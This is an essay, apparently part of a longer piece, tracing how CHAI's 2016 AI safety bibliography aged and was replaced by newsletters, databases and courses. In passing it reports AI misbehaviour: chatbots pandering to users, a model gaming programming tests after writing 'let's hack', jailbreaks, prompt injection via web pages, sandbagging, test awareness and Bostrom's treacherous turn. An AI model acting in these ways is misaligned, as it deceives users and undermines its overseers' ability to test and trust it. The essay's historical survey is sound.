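All seven problems are still there. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, but CHAI's preferred solution, the cooperative approach later called "assistance games", had only five outputs. Only six agendas address the difficulty of keeping a system corrigible. *technical ai safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, no longer gives corrigibility its own category and lists it as one of seven examples under a heading on how strong optimisation goes wrong.

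Language models have changed several of the problems. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped prepare *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), and Russell was on the steering committee. Reward hacking now includes chatbots that learn to pander to users because users approve of it. This is a serious warning for any method based on approval, although Christiano specified approval after long thought, which a quick rating does not measure. In another case, a model wrote "let's hack" and then passed programming tests without solving the intended problems.

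Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, are a counterpart to Szegedy's altered images. One competition produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems already in use. AI companies also now routinely use AI to supervise AI, which was Christiano's idea, but Casper and Mindermann warn that nobody has verified that the supervisors are aligned.

Transparency has grown most, and researchers can now read the reasoning that a language model writes out before answering, though this doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Casper and Mindermann are also unsure how much practical value studying a model's internal workings has compared with simpler methods. Transparency was the longest of CHAI's technical categories, so it gave students plenty to read, but it may have been a less reliable choice for those who wanted to make AI safe.

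Some current problems have no real counterpart on the list. Developers now worry about models that recognise when they are being tested, or that deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. They also have to deal with downloadable models whose safeguards anyone can remove, and with agents that follow instructions hidden on a web page. A new line of research began with the discovery that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave generally.

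The compilers don't deserve blame for most of this. The closest thing they had to a modern language model was a network that wrote text one character at a time, which Andrej Karpathy described in a blog post they filed under transparency. They did include several papers on how AI agents might cooperate, a subject Russell still considered understudied in 2020.

The lack of a category on testing is harder to excuse. In a chapter of *Superintelligence* that the compilers rated 1, Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and being watched, then turns on people once it is strong enough. Students would have learned from him why good behaviour in a test might mean very little, but the list had no section on designing better tests.

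## Who used the list and what replaced it

Several people and organisations linked to the bibliography from their own reading lists. The links show what the recommenders thought it was good for, but not how many readers followed them.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, listed fewer than 40 readings on the field's main ideas in *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016). She left out areas she considered less neglected, such as safe exploration, interpretability (which CHAI called transparency) and adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. For these she recommended CHAI's list and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

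This suited the CHAI list well, since transparency and robustness were its longest technical categories. The list had little on corrigibility, but Krakovna covered it herself with four papers, three of which were also on the CHAI list.

Readers who followed her link may not have seen everything she was recommending. With the priority threshold at 2, the page showed only 10 of the 28 transparency entries and 13 of the 24 on robustness. A forum user who recommended the list elsewhere advised people to change the setting to 3 or 4 to see more papers, which suggests the page hid them by default.

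The Future of Life Institute's copy of Krakovna's page is dated 29 February 2016, six months before CHAI opened. But it includes work from 2017, so the link to CHAI came with a later revision. Krakovna published a version on her own blog in October 2017, titled *Introductory resources on AI safety research*, and has since pointed its readers to a newer page, *AI Safety Resources*.

### The 80,000 Hours recommendations

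80,000 Hours went further than Krakovna and told readers to use CHAI's list instead of its own. A note above the readings in Leike's syllabus called CHAI's list "more comprehensive and up-to-date". It was more comprehensive, since it had most of the same textbooks plus a large collection of alignment papers.

The list soon went out of date. CHAI last updated the page in April 2017, according to the same forum user. That June, Christiano, Leike and several colleagues published a paper on training a system by showing people pairs of short clips of its behaviour and asking which they preferred. AI companies later used this approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. Krakovna included the paper, but a student relying on CHAI's list would have missed it, even though one of its authors had written the syllabus that the list replaced.

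80,000 Hours also included the bibliography in its *AI policy and security/safety introductory reading list*, which gives up to three stars to the most important readings. Russell's book *Human Compatible* has three. The bibliography comes last, with no stars, as a source of "lots of technical AI safety reading". The reading list also includes the final report of a US national security commission, published in March 2021, so 80,000 Hours was still pointing people interested in policy to the bibliography, as optional reading, about four years after its last update.

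Some recommendations of the bibliography were a poor fit for their readers. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *AI Ethics & Implications* page lists it alongside a TED talk by Russell and several podcasts. Someone who enjoyed the talk and clicked on the bibliography would have found machine learning textbooks and mathematical papers.

### CHAI's other work with newcomers

CHAI seems to have attached little importance to the list by 2020. Russell's 38-page progress report for that year never mentions it, even where it describes how the centre trained students. This is only weak evidence that the list had little effect, because Russell was describing the centre's accomplishments, and a web page that nobody had updated for three years would not have been an impressive one. But he did mention podcast interviews and a newsletter's subscriber count, so he would probably have included the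 bibliography if he had thought it brought many people into the field.

Students at CHAI had much more help than any reading list could give. They could get advice from faculty and graduate students, attend two weekly seminars, take or help teach graduate courses, and select and mentor interns. The graduate students thought they learned even more from informal contact with one another and with the rest of Berkeley's AI laboratory.

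The courses had at least one traceable success. Jaime Fisac became interested in CHAI's work through Russell's 2016 course on human-compatible AI. He later co-wrote several of the centre's papers and became an assistant professor at Princeton. Russell had no similar story about a reader of the bibliography, but researchers are much more likely to notice a student in their own classroom than a stranger who reads their website.

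CHAI also held an annual workshop. According to Timelines, the first began on 5 May 2017, about five months after the list appeared. The workshop grew from 30 participants that year to 50 in 2018, 90 in 2019 and 150 in 2020, when the pandemic moved it online. Just over half of the 2020 participants said it had led them to make significant changes to their work. This is encouraging, but they were judging their own behaviour and there was no comparison group.

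The workshop was hard for outsiders to get into because CHAI drew up the guest list from past participants' recommendations. Some of the centre's students advised outsiders, including graduate students at other universities and people they met at conferences. Getting this advice still depended on making contact with one of the students, whereas anyone with an internet connection could read the bibliography.

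Russell's textbook was available to far more people than either. By 2020, almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries used it. In 2016, the bibliography's compilers had treated the textbook as background to read before the alignment research, but the fourth edition, published in 2020, covers the risks of giving a machine a fixed objective and includes most of the technical material from CHAI's main papers. The number of universities doesn't show how many lecturers taught those parts, but even a small fraction of them would have reached many students who had never looked for a reading list on alignment.

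### Keeping track of the research

The number of alignment papers grew quickly after 2016, and someone had to keep finding and describing new ones. Rohin Shah, who joined CHAI as a PhD student in autumn 2017, started the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*. By September 2020 it had more than 1,700 subscribers and a team of 12, who had summarised almost 1,500 papers. All the summaries were in a public spreadsheet with about seven times as many entries as the bibliography.

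A weekly newsletter is a better way to keep a catalogue current, because its writers have a regular reason to look for new work and subscribers notice when it stops. It is less useful to a beginner, who can't read 1,500 summaries and doesn't yet know which ones to search for.

The TAI Safety Bibliographic Database, released around the end of 2020, was more systematic. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The database listed about 930 items and gave citation counts for nearly all the papers that could have them. Its two compilers hoped to help donors compare research organisations and to provide a base for future reviews of the field. They didn't try to judge how good or important each paper was.

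To decide which papers counted as safety research, the compilers excluded any that somebody would probably have written without worrying about transformative AI. A machine learning researcher objected that this was unfair to people outside the well-known safety organisations, since the compilers had included similar papers from DeepMind. He suggested adding early work that had started an important line of research, such as a paper on altered images by Szegedy and colleagues that CHAI had rated 1.

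One of the compilers liked the idea but could not tell from the abstracts which papers were notable. Neither compiler had the technical expertise to follow the citations, and the database was a side project. CHAI's ratings were inconsistent and largely unexplained, but they came from people who knew the research. A much larger catalogue without such ratings couldn't help a student choose between papers.

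### Courses

Courses replaced the list as a guide to what beginners should read. The most influential was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which used Ngo's curriculum. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. Effective Altruism Cambridge, a group interested in using evidence to do the most good, began running the course in 2021. One early round had about 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

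The organisers put participants in groups of four to six with similar knowledge of machine learning and safety. Each group met its facilitator every week for seven weeks, and participants then spent several weeks on their own projects. People who knew little machine learning could begin with an extra week that included a lecture and group exercises.

All this took much more labour than a web page. For the next round, the organisers offered facilitators $1,000 each for two to three hours' work a week. At that rate, 25 facilitators would cost $25,000, or about $170 for each of 150 participants. Much of that money would pay for someone to answer questions and notice when a participant had misunderstood the reading, which the bibliography could not do.

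The readings had also changed. In the late 2021 version, the seven main weeks had 27 core readings outside the part on inverse reinforcement learning, and only four of them, including a chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, dated from 2016 or earlier. The week on learning from people included cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but most of the material was less than five years old, so even a very good list from 2016 would have needed substantial revision by then.

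*Resources that (I think) new alignment researchers should know about*, a guide last updated in February 2023, calls the course "the most common starting point". It also warns that people who all read the same curriculum may end up thinking alike, a particular problem if the field's existing ideas are inadequate. The bibliography's 210 entries gave students more room to follow different interests, though most students probably started with the same few entries rated 1.

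By then BlueDot, an organisation that grew out of the Cambridge group, was running the course. Reynolds estimated in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* that it took about 30 hours in total. In April 2024, 80,000 Hours noted at the top of Leike's syllabus that the field had "progressed substantially" since 2016, and recommended the course's curriculum, a companion course on AI governance, and two newer collections of resources. The editors left the old recommendation further down the page, where it still described CHAI's list as up to date seven years after the list's last update.

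Newer introductions work differently from CHAI's list. The reading group that MAIA ran at MIT in summer 2026, for example, lasted eight weeks, and teaching assistants led weekly meetings in small sections. Participants had no work between meetings apart from a self-paced introduction to machine learning. CHAI's list came without a teacher or a timetable, and its top-rated entries alone would have taken far longer to read.

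MAIA also put the topics in a sensible order. Participants start with how neural networks work and how fast AI is improving, then study why a system might learn the wrong goal and what harm it could do. They then cover possible solutions, such as monitoring a model's behaviour and examining its internal workings. They finish with law and policy, including liability and export controls, and with careers in research. CHAI's bibliography had no governance category and listed technical problems alphabetically, from corrigibility to transparency.

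For most beginners in 2026, the MIT group is the better place to start. It can't replace the whole bibliography, however, because eight meetings aren't enough to prepare someone to do research. The bibliography included textbooks on probability, logic and reinforcement learning for that purpose. Some newer programmes prepare people for particular kinds of work. ARENA, for example, teaches the machine learning engineering needed for technical alignment jobs. Someone who wants to do mathematical theory still has to find the right textbooks, and the old list remains quite useful for that.

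### The list in 2026

There are now so many courses and reading lists that people compile lists of them. *Lots of Links*, a collection by Linsefors last updated in December 2024, advises newcomers who feel overwhelmed to contact a guidance service called AI Safety Quest or to look only at the highlighted links. The highlighting serves much the same purpose as CHAI's threshold of 1.

*AISafety.com*, a site run largely by volunteers, is another such collection. A preview version of its *Self-study* page, saved in May 2026, has 24 courses and reading lists, including courses from Harvard and Stanford, a 75-minute course from Google DeepMind, and four courses from BlueDot. It also includes CHAI's bibliography, directly after Krakovna's list.

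The entry describes the bibliography as a list of ideas that "CHAI believes warrant further attention and research". That wording is almost unchanged from CHAI's own introduction, written about ten years earlier. Because the entry gives no date, a student could easily mistake it for a statement of the centre's current priorities. The copy on gwern.net still shows what CHAI recommended in 2016.
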